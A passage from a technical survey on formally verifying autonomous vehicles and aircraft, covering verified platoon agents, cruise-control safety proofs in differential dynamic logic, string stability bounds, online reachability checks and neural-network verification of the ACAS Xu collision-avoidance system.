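then the full system $V_1 \parallel A_1 \parallel C \parallel A_2 \parallel V_2$ satisfies both the agent property $\varphi_a$ and the timing property $\varphi_t$.

The untimed models of the vehicle and radio over-approximate the timed ones, so whatever AJPF proves with them also holds in the timed system. The property must be local, meaning that it mentions only one agent's own beliefs, goals and actions. The results for the separate agents can then be combined.

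The proof of the timing property relies on the agents having no timers and on the theorem's assumption that their computation takes no time. Replacing $A$ with $A'$ therefore leaves every delay in the system unchanged.

AJPF shows that the agent does not start the lane change unless it believes that the leader has agreed, and Uppaal shows that the leader agrees only after the gap has opened. Both results are needed to connect the lane change to the gap. Neither proof includes the figure of 17 metres. The Uppaal model represents an open gap as a flag that becomes true after a certain time, while the real distance depends on the sensors and the speed controller.

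The theorem also does not cover requirements that mix beliefs with deadlines, such as "within five seconds of losing radio contact, the agent believes that it has lost contact". Emergency rules often have this form.

The theorem also requires $V'$ and $C'$ to include everything the real vehicle and radio can do. Lane changes always succeeded in the early environment, which violated this condition, so AJPF's results from that environment did not carry over to a real truck.

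### When messages arrive late

Both proofs assume a working radio. Kamali and colleagues considered two further procedures, one to keep the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and one to dissolve it if the delay persists. Adding them made the agent too large for AJPF to verify any property, so the verified program of 2016 contains neither.

The journal version leaves radio failures out of the model on the grounds that a platoon with unreliable communication dissolves, which stops any vehicle from joining or leaving. But this argument relies on the dissolving procedure, one of the two that AJPF could not handle. This is probably the most serious weakness in the case study, because vehicles 5 metres apart have enough braking distance only while the radio keeps reaction times very short.

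### Adding space for the lane change

In the first platoon model, a human driver changes lane, and the model records only whether the change succeeds in time. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* assigns the lane change to a controller and adds a simple model of the road.

Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the stretch of lane it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. It can place a claim on the neighbouring lane, which works like a turn signal. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the vehicle's controller waits. If the overlap lasts too long, the controller gives up and reports this to the agent. If there is no overlap, or it clears in time, the controller turns the claim into a reservation, and the vehicle holds space in both lanes until it has crossed. Any overlap between two reservations counts as a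 collision, even if the vehicles have not touched.

The agent's program needed no new AJPF check because the agent exchanges the same messages in the same order as before. The timed model had to be checked again in Uppaal, which confirmed for a leader and four vehicles that the system cannot get stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the old time bounds still hold.

To prove that reservations never overlap, the paper reuses a more general result from Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. That result holds if all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and no vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while a collision is possible.

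The new controller ensures that the platoon's own trucks meet the second condition. The proof assumes that all other traffic meets it too, but a driver who cuts into the platoon without looking violates it. The proof therefore shows only that the platoon's trucks do not cause a collision by changing lanes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is similarly limited, since it aims only to keep a car from causing accidents.

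### An aircraft agent and the rules of the air

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied AJPF to an agent that takes over many of a pilot's decisions. The agent guides a simulated aircraft through phases such as taxiing, take-off, cruise, emergency avoidance and landing. It polls its subsystems one after another for updates, including air traffic control, the fuel sensor, the route planner and a sensor for nearby aircraft.

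They checked 23 properties. Some come from the official Rules of the Air, such as not taxiing without permission. Others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the unwritten good practice that pilots follow, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

The translation into logic sometimes loses a good deal. One rule requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. Its formal version is

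$$G\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\text{intruder} \;\rightarrow\; F\,\mathbf{B}\,\text{emergency avoidance}\big).$$

If the agent believes there is an intruder, it must eventually believe that it has entered the avoidance phase. The formula includes neither the right turn nor a deadline. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner chooses the correct direction. They use the same formula for two other rules, one on the commander's duty to avoid collisions and one against flying dangerously close to other aircraft.

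Checking a numerical rule requires a more physical model. To check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues added positions, headings and speeds to the environment. An intruder approaches head-on and does not react, and the agent starts the avoidance turn once the intruder comes within sensor range. AJPF verified the 500-foot separation for every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

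They then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The model's aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly, whereas the simulator's took about 13 seconds, turning at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced its closest approach to 929 feet, and the 500-foot limit still held in a second check.

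The remaining difference of 109 feet also makes the model optimistic. This doesn't change the result here because the margin is large. But a model that turns faster than the aircraft is not an over-approximation, so a proof about the model does not automatically hold for the aircraft. If the limit had been 900 feet, the improved model would have passed at this sensor range and the simulated aircraft would have failed.

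A more realistic environment can also make a check less thorough. If the sensor's message is either "intruder" or "no intruder", AJPF can try both at every step and cover all the agent's responses. In a physical model, the intruder may never come within range, in which case the avoidance plans never run. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

The most useful finding was a programming error. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. AJPF found the violation in under six minutes. The flight simulations had missed it because the aircraft always started with plenty of fuel. After the repair, AJPF needed almost two hours to confirm that every reading is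 eventually deleted, even though the search covered only 365 states.

Simulation and model checking are worth using together because each found an error that the other had missed, simulation in the platoon study and model checking here.

### Model checking on board

AJPF is too slow to use beyond the design stage. A few systems also run a model checker while the machine is operating, to help choose the next action. Their agents do not learn either, but they work out new plans from fixed rules.

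*Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) describes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent for a car in a parking lot. At the design stage, the model checker MCMAS tests whether the agent's rules, beliefs and actions are consistent. While the car is driving, another model checker, PRISM, calculates each possible movement's probability of success, and the agent chooses the movement with the highest probability. This doesn't by itself guarantee that the chosen movement is safe.

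*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) uses a model checker to produce the plan itself. Speed is the main difficulty. An earlier system used a standard model checker to plan overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car. The search took only about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and exchanging messages brought the delay to about 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues instead built a minimal model checker into the program of a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a cheap Raspberry Pi computer.

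The robot normally drives straight ahead. When the scanner detects an obstacle, the program builds a model with 15 states, which represent positions the robot could reach by driving straight and making quarter turns. It marks which of these are safe and which have a clear path ahead. Then it checks the formula

$$\neg\,\big(\text{safe}\;\; U\;\; (\text{safe} \wedge \text{clear ahead})\big),$$

where $U$ means "until". The formula states that no sequence of moves stays safe until the robot reaches a safe position with a clear path. If there is a way out, the formula is false, and the counterexample is a sequence of moves that leads there. The robot then carries out this sequence. In ordinary model checking a counterexample reveals a fault, but here it is the plan.

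Planning never took more than 22 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond deadline. The scanner delivers about five scans per second, so waiting for new data can take longer than planning. The search itself used less than 400 bytes of memory.

Chandler and colleagues compared the planning robot with a version that reacts to one obstacle at a time. Each made 45 attempts to get out of a dead end. The planning robot had no collisions and the reactive one had three. This difference could be due to chance, and 45 attempts without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of almost 7%. In two five-minute runs around a small enclosure, the reactive robot collided six times and got stuck in a dead end that it had re-entered, for 89 seconds in one run and 79 in the other. The planning robot had no collisions and stayed out of the dead end, although it once needed three plans in a row to do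 so.

The method avoids obstacles but does not steer towards a destination. An attempt to add this ability proved unreliable, partly because errors accumulated in the robot's position estimate. The method also assumes that sensor noise and movement errors stay within set bounds and that nothing else moves. Each plan is based on a single snapshot of the surroundings, so a robot among moving vehicles would also have to predict where they will be as it moves.

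## Proving safe spacing between moving vehicles

The proofs about the truck's agent contain no distances, so they cannot show that two trucks never touch. To prove that, an engineer needs a hybrid system, a model in which positions and speeds change continuously while computers make decisions at separate moments.

A hybrid system has infinitely many states, so a program cannot visit them one by one. A theorem prover instead uses symbols that stand for all positions and speeds at once. Another method computes a reachable set, a region that contains every state the system can reach in the next few seconds of driving.

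### Programs that contain differential equations

A hybrid program describes a hybrid system in a small programming language with seven statements, which Selvaraj and colleagues list as follows:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Sets $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Sets $x$ to any real number |
| $?P$ | Continues if $P$ is true, otherwise discards the run |
| $x' = f(x) \;\&\; Q$ | Lets $x$ follow a differential equation for any length of time during which $Q$ stays true |
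| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha ; \beta$ | Runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, or not at all |

Differential dynamic logic makes statements about such programs. Its formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of $\alpha$. A safety theorem usually has the form

$$\text{start condition} \;\rightarrow\; [\alpha]\,\text{safe}.$$

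Because a run may end at any moment, this covers the whole journey and not only its end.

The second and third statements are especially useful for adaptive agents. The program $a := *;\; ?(-B \le a \le A)$ lets an agent choose any acceleration within fixed limits, for any reason. A proof about this program therefore holds for a hand-written agent, a neural network, and the same network after retraining. Selvaraj and colleagues use this to represent the controller that does a car's ordinary driving, which may be learned. They then prove the safety of a simpler controller that checks the driving controller's requests.

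Tests can also make a proof worthless. A failed test removes the run from the model, so a program whose tests always fail has no runs. In that case $[\alpha]\varphi$ is true for any $\varphi$, even "the cars are in the same place". The modeller must therefore ensure that every car always has a permitted action.

### The proof for two cars

In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used this logic to prove that cars on a motorway do not collide if each follows a simple rule. The smallest version has a leader $\ell$ and a follower $f$ on a straight lane. The leader may do anything from braking at $B$ to accelerating at $A$. The weakest emergency braking of any car is $b$, which is no greater than $B$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the follower gets new data and has up to three options:

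- It may always brake at $b$ or harder.
- It may choose any acceleration from $-B$ to $A$ if it passes a distance test.
- It may stay where it is if its speed is zero.

Both cars then move according to $x' = v$ and $v' = a$ until the next decision. The model includes the option of staying put because it forbids negative speeds. If a stopped car could only brake, no time could pass in the model, and the proof would not cover what happens next.

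The invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} \;<\; x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B}.$$

The left side is where the follower would stop with the weakest brakes, and the right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest. With both cars at 25 m/s, $b = 6$ and $B = 8$ m/s², the gap must exceed 13.0 metres.

To see why the invariant lasts, consider how the leader's stopping point moves:

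$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B}\right) = v_\ell\left(1 + \frac{a_\ell}{B}\right) \ge 0,$$

because $a_\ell$ is never below $-B$. However the leader drives, this point never moves backwards. The same calculation for the follower gives $v_f(1 + a_f/b)$, which is zero or negative if the follower brakes at $b$ or harder. Braking therefore preserves the invariant whatever the leader does.

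With any weaker braking, or none, the follower's stopping point moves forward. The distance test has to leave room for the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at $A$ for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds:

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v_f\right) < x_\ell + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2B}.$$

This is the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in different symbols. With $\varepsilon = 1$ s and $A = 2$ m/s², it again gives 47.7 metres. The follower must brake when the gap is between 13.0 and 47.7 metres. Above 47.7 metres, its agent may take any action until the next decision.

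The cars also cannot touch between decisions. At the first moment of contact their positions would be equal, so the invariant would reduce to $v_f^2/b < v_\ell^2/B$. Since $b$ is no greater than $B$, the follower would have to be slower than the leader, which is a contradiction because a slower follower cannot close the gap.

Loos and colleagues carried out the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The limits $A$, $B$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ remain symbols, so one proof covers all their values.

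### From two cars to a motorway

A longer line of cars brings new dangers. A car might get caught between one that brakes ahead and one that accelerates behind, or the reaction delays might add up along the line until someone crashes. The invariant rules out both. Let car 1 follow car 2, and car 2 follow car 3. Then

$$x_1 + \frac{v_1^2}{2b} < x_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{2B} \le x_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{2b} < x_3 + \frac{v_3^2}{2B}.$$

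The middle step holds because weaker brakes never shorten a car's stopping distance. Each car tracks only the car directly ahead, yet it can stop behind every car further up the lane. The formal proof uses an extended logic that can express "for all cars $i$", so it holds for any number of cars. The equations of motion appear only in the two-car part, so engineers who replace the cruise controller have to redo only that part.

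In the model of Loos and colleagues, a car may enter a lane only where it would already be safely behind the next car and safely ahead of the one behind. Cars therefore never need to ask others to speed up or slow down to make room. Such requests could conflict if two cars merged at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it, because the third car would have to slow down and speed up at once. A car may leave a lane at any time, since the cars behind it can already stop behind everything further ahead. While it changes lanes, it counts as present in both. The final theorem covers any number of cars and lanes.

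The model assumes a straight road, exact measurements, and accelerations that take effect immediately. It treats cars as points, although adding their length is easy. It also assumes that accurate data reaches every car at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds.

Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, drop this last assumption for cars that rely on radio, because no radio link can guarantee that a message ever arrives. Their controller hands the car to its driver if it receives nothing for $T$ seconds. Until then, it may use at most the acceleration

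$$a = \frac{\sqrt{B^2T^2 - 4Bv_fT + 8BD + 4v_\ell^2} - BT - 2v_f}{2T},$$

where $D$ is the gap and both cars can brake at $B$. Separate formulas apply when the car would stop before the timeout or when $a$ is beyond what the car can do. The proof needed 334 interventions by a human user, after which KeYmaera could check it in 24.2 seconds on a laptop. The paper also shows that any higher acceleration would allow a collision.

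Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, 50 metres apart, with $B = 10$ m/s². The formula gives zero for a timeout of 2 seconds, so the follower may hold its speed. For 3.2 seconds it gives $-2.5$ m/s², so the follower has to brake. A longer timeout means fewer handovers but more cautious driving. The paper finds that 3.2 seconds is the best compromise for ten messages per second, gaps of up to 200 metres and speeds from 45 to 75 miles per hour.

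A platoon with 5-metre gaps is far from this compromise. To hold its speed at 25 m/s, a truck would need a timeout of 0.2 seconds, or two messages. The proof also covers only the period before the driver takes over. A driver who needs one second to start braking travels another 25 metres in that time, so the handover is not a realistic fallback for a close platoon.

### Checking each plan while driving

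The motorway proof works because all the cars face the same simple situation. City streets have junctions, parked cars and pedestrians in too many combinations to prove a theorem for each in advance. A car can instead check repeatedly, as it drives, that its next few seconds of driving are safe. Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues developed this approach, called online verification, for cars in ordinary traffic. According to Loos and colleagues, Althoff and colleagues had earlier proved evasive manoeuvres safe for one case, in which a wrong-way driver approaches two automated cars on a three-lane road.

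In each cycle, the car's computer does the following:

1. It computes every place that each other road user could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first short piece of the motion that the agent wants and attaches a fallback manoeuvre to its end, such as braking to a stop in the lane.
3. It checks whether the car, on this combined path, could overlap any of the predicted areas at any moment.
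4. If there is no overlap, the car drives the new piece and stores the new fallback. If there is an overlap, or the check is not finished in time, the car carries out the fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

The predicted areas grow quickly. A car ahead that travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² will be between 11 and 16 metres further on after one second, and between 14 and 34 metres further on after two. The check therefore covers only a few seconds, and the agent's plan has to end in a fallback instead of continuing to the destination.

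An induction argument extends the safety proof from these few seconds to an unlimited time by showing that the car is never on an unchecked path. The car starts out parked, and its fallback is to stay parked. Suppose the car is driving a checked piece of motion with a checked fallback at its end. If the next check succeeds, the car moves on to a new checked piece with its own checked fallback, and the same argument applies again. If the next check fails, the car uses the old fallback, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the other road users could do during the whole manoeuvre.

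This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the agent. A badly trained agent makes the car stop often, but it can't make the car leave the checked paths. The cruise-control proof has the same structure. Its distance test checks $\varepsilon$ seconds of free driving followed by braking, and its invariant is that the braking manoeuvre is still available.

The argument holds only if sensors detect every relevant road user and the car follows its path within a known error. The fallback must also end somewhere the car can safely remain, which is doubtful if it stops on a motorway or a level crossing.

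The hardest assumption is about what other drivers will do. If the prediction included everything they could physically do, any oncoming car might swerve across the centre line, and the automated car could hardly ever move. Engineers therefore assume that other drivers obey certain traffic rules. The proof then shows that the automated car does not cause a collision as long as they do.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) applied a related method to one-tenth-scale racing cars, both in simulation and on hardware. Their program computes where the car could go under its current command. If this region overlaps an obstacle, a safety controller takes over from the main controller. They tested the method with both learned and conventional main controllers.

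However, they assume that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction over the short prediction. This is a reasonable guess but not an over-approximation, since a full-size car that brakes at 8 m/s² is 4 metres behind its predicted position after one second. This type of switch also gives a guarantee only if the safety controller can still avoid a collision from every state in which it may take over. In the induction argument, the stored fallback ensures this.

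### When small errors grow

A platoon can avoid every collision and still drive badly if small speed changes grow from one truck to the next. String stability is the property that rules out this growth. Without it, suppose the lead truck slows by 1 m/s and each truck slows by 5% more than the one ahead. The twentieth follower then slows by 2.7 m/s. In a longer line, the last trucks might stop completely because the first one briefly eased off.

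To define it, let $\delta_i$ be the spacing error of vehicle $i$, the difference between its actual and its desired gap. If the error of one vehicle swings back and forth at a frequency $\omega$, the error of the next swings at the same frequency, at least in a linear model. The ratio of the two amplitudes is the gain $|H(j\omega)|$. The platoon is string stable if

$$|H(j\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega.$$

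Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the strong form in *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons*. A weaker form lets errors grow in the middle of the platoon as long as they shrink again further back.

Keeping a constant distance, such as 5 metres at any speed, makes string stability difficult. Qiu and colleagues examine a controller that adds up three terms: the spacing error times $\alpha$, the speed difference times $\beta$, and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, received by radio, times $\gamma$. If all vehicles use the same settings, the gain is at most 1 only if

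$$\omega^2(\gamma^2 - 1) + 2\alpha(1 - \gamma) \le 0.$$

Slow disturbances grow when $\gamma$ is below 1, and fast ones grow when it is above 1. Only $\gamma = 1$ prevents growth at all frequencies, but the gain is then exactly 1, which leaves no margin for a late message or a slow engine. Qiu and colleagues solve this by giving each vehicle different settings, which become stronger towards the back of the platoon.

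### The shortest string-stable gap

The more common solution is to let the desired gap grow with speed $v$ as $d + hv$, where $d$ is the distance at standstill and $h$ is the time gap. The minimum $h$ depends mainly on how long the engine and brakes take to respond to a command.

Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, calculate this for a response delay of at most $\tau_0$. Their controller multiplies the spacing error by $k_p$, the speed difference by $k_v$ and the received acceleration of the vehicle ahead by $k_a$. They show that the platoon is string stable if

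$$k_v + hk_p \le \frac{1 - k_a^2}{2\tau_0} \quad\text{and}\quad 2hk_v + h^2k_p \ge 2(1 - k_a).$$

The left condition keeps the follower from reacting so strongly that its delay makes it overshoot. The right one makes it react strongly enough for errors to shrink. It is easiest to meet both when $k_p$ is very small. They then require $k_v$ to be at least $(1-k_a)/h$ and at most $(1-k_a^2)/(2\tau_0)$, which is possible if

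$$h > \frac{2\tau_0}{1 + k_a}.$$

Without radio, $k_a$ is zero and the bound is $2\tau_0$. With data from $r$ vehicles ahead, it is $4\tau_0/\big((1+r)(1+rk_a)\big)$. For a delay of 0.5 seconds and a speed of 25 m/s, this gives the following results:

| Data received by radio | $k_a$ | Time gap | Distance, without $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 s | 25 m |
| From one vehicle ahead | 0.5 | 0.667 s | 16.7 m |
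| From three vehicles ahead | 0.2 | 0.313 s | 7.8 m |

Ma and colleagues call these values minimums, but their theorem proves only that any longer gap can be made string stable, not that every shorter one fails. In their simulations with one vehicle's data, errors died out at a time gap of 0.7 seconds and grew at 0.6, which suggests that shorter gaps do fail.

These figures also assume that radio messages arrive instantly. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, cite a bound that includes a radio delay $\theta$:

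$$h_{\min} = \frac{2(\tau + \theta)}{2k_a + 1}.$$

For $\tau = 0.5$ s and $k_a = 0.5$, the minimum time gap is $\tau + \theta$, where $\theta$ is the radio delay. A delay of 0.04 seconds gives a time gap of 0.54 seconds, or 13.5 metres at 25 m/s, and a delay of 0.2 seconds gives 17.5 metres. With no delay the formula gives 12.5 metres, less than the 16.7 in the table, because the two bounds come from different models of the vehicle and its controller. Each additional 0.04 seconds of delay adds a metre at this speed, and this effect is clearer than the exact minimum.

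Massow and colleagues found experiments confirming string stability with this radio pattern at time gaps as short as 0.25 seconds, for identical vehicles. At 25 m/s that gap is 6.25 metres, so such experiments have not shown that a platoon with 5-metre gaps is string-stable at this speed.

### String stability without collision freedom, and the reverse

The string-stable gap with one vehicle's data is 16.7 metres, or 21.7 metres including the 5 metres at standstill that Ma and colleagues use. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower can manage only 6 m/s², the follower needs 25.5 metres, made up of 13.0 metres for the difference in braking and the 12.5 metres it travels before its brakes respond. A platoon spaced at 21.7 metres would therefore absorb every small disturbance but still crash in this emergency stop.

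The cruise-control proof shows that its cars can always stop in time, but it allows each car to brake harder than the one ahead. Braking could therefore intensify from car to car without causing a collision.

Massow and colleagues give up string stability so that cars can leave a traffic light with the same spacing they had while waiting, which lets more of them through on green. In simulation with their tightest controller, the peak acceleration demand rose by 3.6% from each car to the next. At that rate, a demand of 2 m/s² reaches the controller's limit of 4 m/s² after about 20 cars, so they limit the length of the platoon.

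Massow and colleagues tested close following on a former airfield, with one automated car behind a lead car at a nominal gap of 2.95 metres. Several hundred trials produced no critical situation, and the crash protection on the bumpers was never needed. But the drivers kept a larger distance for the emergency-braking tests. In the simulated emergency stops all cars had identical brakes, and Massow and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general guarantee. A car braking at 8.33 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 11.6 metres. A follower with 20% weaker brakes needs 2.9 metres more, which is almost the whole gap even with no delay.

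### Vehicles that estimate their own response

The bounds above use the slowest response that any vehicle might have. The true response depends on the vehicle, its load and the road, so some controllers estimate it while driving. *Correct Online Estimation of the Powertrain Time Constants in Adaptive Vehicular Platooning* (Wen, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary vehicle with a known response and string-stable behaviour as a reference. The real vehicle's controller adjusts its estimate until the real vehicle behaves like the imaginary one.

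Older methods of this type can settle on a wrong estimate of the engine's response. A vehicle at constant speed hardly uses that response, so its data contain little information about it. The gap between the vehicles looks right, and the error appears only when the leader starts to speed up and slow down. Wen and colleagues prove that their method's estimate converges to the true value as long as the acceleration changes, even briefly.

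They simulated a leader and four followers. Their method's estimates reached the correct values within about one second, while those of a standard adaptive method were still wrong after three. They then held all the estimates fixed and let the leader vary its speed. The spacing errors disappeared with the new method but not with the standard one. In CarSim, a more detailed vehicle simulator, the errors came close to zero without reaching it, because the simulated vehicles were more complex than the model in the proof.

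Wen and colleagues prove that the vehicle's behaviour approaches string-stable behaviour over time, but their proof does not guarantee a minimum gap until then. In their simulation, the first follower starts 2 metres behind the leader and 2 m/s faster. Without braking, it would close that gap in one second, about as long as the estimate takes to converge.

It is safer to use the delay estimate to improve the ride and keep a separate distance test that assumes the worst case. The test remains valid even when the estimate is wrong, provided that its reaction time includes the slowest response. Using the estimate to follow more closely is riskier. If a vehicle finds that its delay is 0.3 seconds instead of the assumed 0.5, the bound of Ma and colleagues falls from 16.7 to 10 metres at 25 m/s. To use the shorter distance safely, the vehicle would need to know how wrong its estimate could be at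 that moment, and a proof of eventual convergence does not give that error.

### Learned platoon controllers

Less evidence supports learned controllers. In *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides which vehicles in mixed traffic should form a platoon. In simulation, it improved their measure of traffic stability by 51% when more than a tenth of the vehicles were both automated and connected. The simulation has a single lane, no radio or sensor delay, and platoons that form instantly. Because delay sets the minimum time gap, the result gives little information about how closely real vehicles could follow each other. The better stability score also does not guarantee that no disturbance will grow.

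Some learned controllers have a stability proof. Qin and colleagues cite one by Liu and colleagues with guaranteed string stability for groups in which human-driven vehicles travel between automated ones in a prescribed order. However, the gain condition is generally hard to apply to a neural network. In a linear controller, doubling a disturbance doubles the response, so a single gain at each frequency covers disturbances of every size. A network may damp a gentle slowdown but amplify a sharp one, so engineers then have to state string stability for a specified range of disturbances.

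Proving that a learned controller avoids collisions requires no such analysis if a verified test checks each of its commands, as in the models of Selvaraj and colleagues. The test does not make the platoon string stable, and may even make it less stable, because each override with hard braking sends a new disturbance to the vehicles behind.

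## Verifying neural networks that steer drones away from collisions

Engineers can verify a trained network before it enters service, instead of treating it as a black box and testing every command it issues. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a popular test case for this kind of verification.

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successors to the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners. Its designers used a computer to calculate its decisions rather than writing them by hand. They modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities, and set penalties for near mid-air collisions and unnecessary alerts. The computer then produced a large table with a score for each piece of advice in each state.

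The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which leaves the drone free to continue, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

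This table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a replacement that needs less than 3 MB. It consists of 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and calculates a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks do not change in flight.

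### Why a network needs its own methods

The platoon agent's plans include conditions for when each action is allowed, which a checker can use. An ACAS Xu network consists of about 13,000 numbers, none of which has a meaning by itself. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for all the points between the entries. Developers ran an early version through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left infinitely many inputs untested.

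The building blocks are simple. Each of the 300 inner nodes in a network adds up weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

If an engineer knows which ReLUs are active (passing on their input) and which are inactive, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But 300 ReLUs allow $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of these combinations cannot occur, and a verification tool has to rule them out without listing each one. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially.

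### A network small enough for the page

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1) + \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

The specification is $y \le 1$. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible values at each node. Both $2x-1$ and $1-2x$ lie between $-1$ and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at most 2, which does not prove the specification.

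The true maximum is 1. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = 0$, but interval arithmetic does not track this dependence and adds the two maximums, so its bound of 2 is a false alarm caused by over-approximation.

Splitting the input range at $x = 0.5$ removes it:

- For $x$ from 0 to 0.5, $2x-1$ is never positive, so the first ReLU gives 0. The second gives at most 1, so $y \le 1$.
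- For $x$ from 0.5 to 1, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first at most 1, so again $y \le 1$.

Another method keeps track of $x$ and needs no split. For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, the graph of $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. With $z = 2x-1$ this line is $x$, and with $z = 1-2x$ it is $1-x$. Therefore

$$y \le x + (1 - x) = 1.$$

In larger networks, such linear bounds usually overestimate the true maximum. Tools then split the problem into cases, either by dividing the input range or by treating one ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other, and calculate new bounds for each case. If the specification were $y \le 0.9$, splitting could not prove it, because $x = 0$ gives $y = 1$.

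### Reluplex and its successors

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first it lets these variables violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs needed splitting.

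Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements on the ACAS Xu networks. These are five of them:

| Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
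| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Another proof took 50 hours for a single network. One requirement, that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, turned out to be a poor specification. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

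Current tools are far faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest that included 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, including the five that Reluplex could not finish. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, but better bounds matter too. Even a deliberately minimal tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 92. In two months, two researchers working with an AI coding agent built the tool that placed second overall.

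Verifiers can also be wrong. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues state that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure and another tool had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply proofs that another program can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

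A yes-or-no answer also does not show how much of the input range violates a requirement. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. Its bounds for the ACAS Xu networks are mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool. The probability depends on how likely each encounter is, so the calculation requires a realistic model of air traffic as well as the network.

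### Requirements for more of the input range

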